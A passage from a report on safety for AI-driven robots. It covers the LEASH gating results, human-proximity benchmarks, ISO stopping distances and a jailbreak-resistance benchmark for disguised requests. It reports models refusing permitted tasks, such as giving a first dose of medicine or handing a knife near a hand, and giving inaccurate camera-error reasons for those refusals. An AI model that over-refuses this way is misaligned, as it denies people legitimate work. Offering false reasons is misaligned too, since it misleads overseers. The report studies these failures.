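| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Without LEASH, harm rates ranged from 9.06% for Gemini in simulation to 76.92% for Grok on the physical robot (10 of 13 runs). LEASH lowered harm and raised safe success for every model. The physical results are uncertain because a model with no harm in 13 runs could still have a true harm rate of about 20%.

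LEASH was less effective with Luna and Grok, which often failed to follow instructions and moved unpredictably. In physical trials, both hit the table. The gates check whether an action makes sense, but not whether the arm will carry it out steadily. A motion filter addresses a different part of the problem than the gates do, and developers such as Google DeepMind use several layers of safeguards.

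### Where LEASH helps and where it costs success

Astra's overall safe success rate rose by 1.8 percentage points only because the refusal tasks added 3.6 points. On all the other tasks combined, its safe success rate fell from 74.6% to 72.0%.

The loss came from the memory tasks, where Astra's safe successes fell from 30 of 45 runs to 22, and Sol's from 28 to 22. Neither model had caused any harm in these tasks without LEASH, so the extra caution prevented nothing there. (Both models also declined to give even the first, permitted dose of medicine in every run, with or without LEASH.)

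The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the written policy, because the planners without LEASH received neither. The policy probably accounts for much of their combined effect, because the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful tasks in simulation, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves.

We also don't know how often the action and commit gates reject safe actions. With Astra and Sol as planners, more than 99.9% of the actions these gates approved were safe. But the robot never carries out rejected actions, so the test can't show whether those actions would have been safe.

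A comparison of reviewers suggests that false rejections do matter. When GPT-6 Luna replaced Jev as the reviewer, Astra safely completed 87.3% of the plan-repair tasks instead of 60.3%, again with no harm. Luna was too slow for regular use, taking about 12 seconds per review compared with Jev's 1.5 to 2 seconds.

With Jev, LEASH added little time for Astra and Sol. The average simulated run took 249.28 seconds instead of 245.21, an increase of 1.66%. A task needs ten or more reviews, which should add at least 15 seconds. Other parts of the runs must therefore have become shorter, perhaps because the robot refused harmful tasks sooner. The percentage is also small because these robots already take four minutes per task. A two-second review would increase the running time by a much larger percentage if the robot finished in 20 seconds.

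Zhu and colleagues estimate that the gates' tokens cost \$0.00522 per run, or 0.66% of the \$0.791 total. This estimate excludes the extra tokens the planner uses to read the policy and replace rejected actions.

### The Human-Presence Gap

The four models that caused no physical harm with LEASH all failed to complete the same two tasks. One was to move a cleaver to a basket while a person's hand was in the direct path, and the other was to put a small knife on the table close to a person's hand. A mannequin stood in for the person, and the blades were silicone.

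Astra had safely completed similar simulated tasks, with a wider range of objects, in 30 of 36 runs, and Sol in 25. On the physical robot without LEASH, both declined to move the arm, as did Gemini and Claude. With LEASH, some runs got as far as lifting the arm or moving the knife, but none completed the task. Zhu and colleagues call this difference between simulation and the physical robot the Human-Presence Gap. The gap is less clear for Gemini, which was already over-cautious in simulation, where it completed none of its 18 handovers of knives, scissors and other sharp tools.

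The models' stated reasons for declining were inaccurate cameras and calibration errors. But when the team replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started at once with the same cameras. The team suspects that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious around people.

The models' explanation could still be partly true. A camera error of two centimetres may be acceptable when the robot moves a cleaver past a phone, but not past a hand. To tell whether the caution is reasonable or excessive, researchers would need to measure how accurately the robot can steer around the hand.

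## How robot developers combine these methods

Developers combine several safeguards because each one can miss hazards that another would catch. For example, a filter that measures distance won't keep a phone out of water, and a planner that can predict water damage may not detect the robot's elbow approaching a glass. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but a hazard has to pass through all of them to cause an accident.

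The safeguards fall into three groups. Semantic safeguards address the meaning of an instruction or scene, physical ones address movement and contact, and operational ones address how people use the robot. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, Robotics and Automation News (2025) lists reasoning about safety, Gemini's existing content policies and a low-level collision-avoidance system. Google DeepMind names the operational group without listing its parts, but supervision and restrictions on use would belong there.

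Stacking safety layers helps more when they miss different hazards. If each of three layers independently misses 10% of hazards, one hazard in 1,000 gets past all three. But collision avoidance misses every hazard that involves no collision. If the supervisor has also left the room, only the semantic layer can catch those hazards, and it misses one in ten.

### An unsafe instruction

Suppose someone tells a robot, "Put the phone in the sink with the plates," and the sink is full.

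The content policies probably won't stop this, because they prevent the model from generating harmful content, and the sentence about the phone is harmless as text. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, complies with these policies about as well as the general-purpose model it is based on, according to its Google DeepMind model card.

The planner has the best chance of catching the problem. It has to recognise the phone and the water, then either refuse to call the skill that would move the phone or ask the user what they meant.

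If the planner calls the skill anyway, a VLA takes over. In version 1.5, the VLA could also reason before moving, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes how it split long tasks into shorter segments. This reasoning gives it another chance to notice the water. However, a VLA that receives only "place the black object in the sink" has less information than the planner had.

Collision avoidance then lets the movement continue because it is gentle and passes through empty space. After that, only a person can stop the robot. ER 2 can detect some failures from live video, such as spills and slips, but by the time the video shows a wet phone, the phone is already damaged.

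### Testing whether the planner acts, asks or refuses

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this planning stage. Hansen and Xu list four abilities it tests. The examples here are invented.

| Ability | Situation | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing safety constraints | The next skill would lower a phone into water | Don't call the skill |
| Monitoring the surroundings | A child walks up to the sink | Stop the arm |
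| Judging what is physically possible | The plates are stacked too high for the gripper | Report that the task can't be done as asked |
| Seeking clarification | Two phones are on the table and the user wants "my phone" | Ask which one |

A useful score has to count needless refusals and questions as well as dangerous calls, so that a planner can't do well by refusing or asking about everything.

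The planner's answers only partly determine what the robot does. For ordinary tasks, Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person controlling the robot remotely. If a failure persists with a skilled operator, it is more likely to come from the planner. A similar comparison in safety tests would help separate bad decisions from clumsy movements.

### An unexpected person

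Even when the instruction is harmless, someone may walk towards the robot while it works. ER 2 is supposed to detect the person and call a tool that stops the robot. Hansen and Xu report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear, but they give no success rate.

Deciding to resume needs as much care as deciding to stop. If the person has crouched behind the table to pick something up, the area may look clear on camera while they are still there.

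Parada calls stopping for people a key requirement of safety standards for robots that work alongside them. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, allows several ways of sharing a workspace. One is to keep enough distance for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, that distance is

$$S = v_p(t_r+t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m$$

Here $v_p$ is the person's speed and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards them. The time $t_r$ is how long the system takes to react, $t_s$ is how long the robot takes to stop, $b$ is its braking distance, and $m$ is a margin for sensor errors and outstretched arms.

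Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 7.5 cm while braking. With a margin of 20 cm and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the required distance between them is about 0.97 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it is about 2.86 metres. The system that reacts more slowly can be just as safe, but the robot has to stop for people across nearly nine times as much floor area.

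Another permitted approach is to limit how hard the robot can press against or strike each part of a person's body. The robot can then keep working close to people, but it usually has to move more slowly and carry less.

### Why a good model is not a certified safeguard

Standards also specify how reliable a safety function must be. A common requirement for industrial robots, called performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

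Suppose a vision-language model fails to detect one person in 1,000. That is 99.9% accuracy, which would be an excellent score on most AI benchmarks. But if people approach the robot ten times an hour, the model will miss someone about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as the requirement allows.

Google DeepMind doesn't present its model as a replacement for certified equipment. It described the stopping feature in version 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2's model card prohibits use in safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. That last category could cover many ordinary robot jobs if read literally, since a humanoid that drops a box can damage property.

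A sensor that slows the robot without input from the model can partly fill this gap. But a humanoid is harder to stop safely than an arm bolted to a table, because it may fall on a nearby person if it loses power.

These distance and force limits would not keep the phone dry. The standards address hazards like this mainly through a risk assessment, in which the company installing the robot examines the particular job, including the tools and objects the robot will hold. This is practical for a robot that packs the same car parts every day, but much harder for a household robot that accepts any instruction, because nobody can list in advance everything it might pick up.

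### Disguised requests

Google DeepMind released another benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, on November 10, 2026. It tests whether a robot's model resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. The company reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, and 82% for ER 2.

But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company did not say the 99.5% figure was a score on the new benchmark. It also described Argon as a simulation engine that helped develop Gemini Robotics 2.5. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot running Gemini Robotics 2.5 would resist the same requests.

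The improvement is still large, from an 18% attack success rate to 0.5%, but it is less valuable against attackers who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At ER 2's 18% rate, four attempts would give a 55% chance.

Resisting disguised requests is also only one part of safety, because a model that is very hard to trick can still do something unsafe, such as carrying a cup of water over a laptop. Without LEASH, Argon caused harm or danger in about 9% of the simulated RoboRisk runs, and most of those tasks contained no planted instructions.

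### The factory trial

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the new VLA as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. The main published workplace result is a 96% success rate for picking and packing parts at Mercedes-Benz.

Without the number of trials, a reader can't tell whether 96% means 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. The first result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 80%, while the second puts it between roughly 95% and 97%.

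What happened in the other 4% also matters. A robot might fail to pack a part because it stopped when a worker came too close, in which case the safeguard worked, or because it dropped the part on the worker's foot. A single success rate counts both as failures, and EconoTimes doesn't report what caused the failures or how often people stepped in.

The same problem affects Google DeepMind's earlier results. A humanoid robot running Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of its attempts to screw one in. A failed attempt could leave the bulb loose in its socket or broken on the floor.

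### Other developers

Physical Intelligence relies more on people to correct the robot during training. Their corrections can teach a robot to avoid a spill, but human correction isn't a safeguard when no operator is present. Outside developers who adapt the company's models to their own robots take on part of the responsibility for safe behaviour.

Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on reasoning about hazards, and its benchmarks let other researchers test that ability. Both companies depend on whoever builds the complete robot to provide its physical limits.

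Outside tests support keeping safety limits, such as a cap on force, separate from the model. After Robocurve's trials with real robot arms, Popular AI argued that having the model refuse requests can help but is a weak safeguard for a machine. A force limit works whether or not the model has understood the request.

### Who chooses the balance

No single company decides how cautious a robot will be.

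| Who decides | What they control |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in refusals and who can use the model |
| Robot builder or integrator | Available skills, speed and force limits, and stopping distances |
| Company or household using the robot | Tasks, supervision and where people can walk |

These choices depend on each other. ER 2 can stop a robot by calling a safety tool, but only if the developer has connected one. If that tool takes a second to respond, a better planner won't make up for the delay.

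Google DeepMind also controls risk by limiting access. ER 2 is available to developers generally, while the VLAs went to early-access partners. Restricting access gives the company more control over who uses its models to move robots, but it doesn't make the models safer. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot and that users are responsible for using the models safely.

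That responsibility is considerable for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot and can work offline, where safeguards on a remote server can't protect it. Parada reports that developers can adapt the model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. A set that small will usually not include rare hazards. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) also lists unfamiliar tasks as a weakness.

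### The pressure to keep moving

A cautious robot loses working time every day, while the accident it prevents may be years away. If people walk past a factory robot 60 times in an eight-hour shift and it stops for 20 seconds each time, it loses 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. A manager will see that loss in the first week and may be tempted to shrink the stopping zone.

Developers face similar pressure to make robots faster. Parada acknowledges that Google DeepMind's humanoids still need to move more quickly, and Hansen and Xu promote ER 2's ability to plan its next step while the robot is moving, which removes "stop-and-think" pauses. This should make robots more useful, but they still need to pause for a safety check before actions that can't be undone.

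Speed can also improve safety, because a robot whose model reacts sooner needs less distance to stop. Timing errors matter too. ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average when locating events in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. At a pouring rate of 50 millilitres per second, stopping that late would add about 48 millilitres, enough to overflow a nearly full cup.
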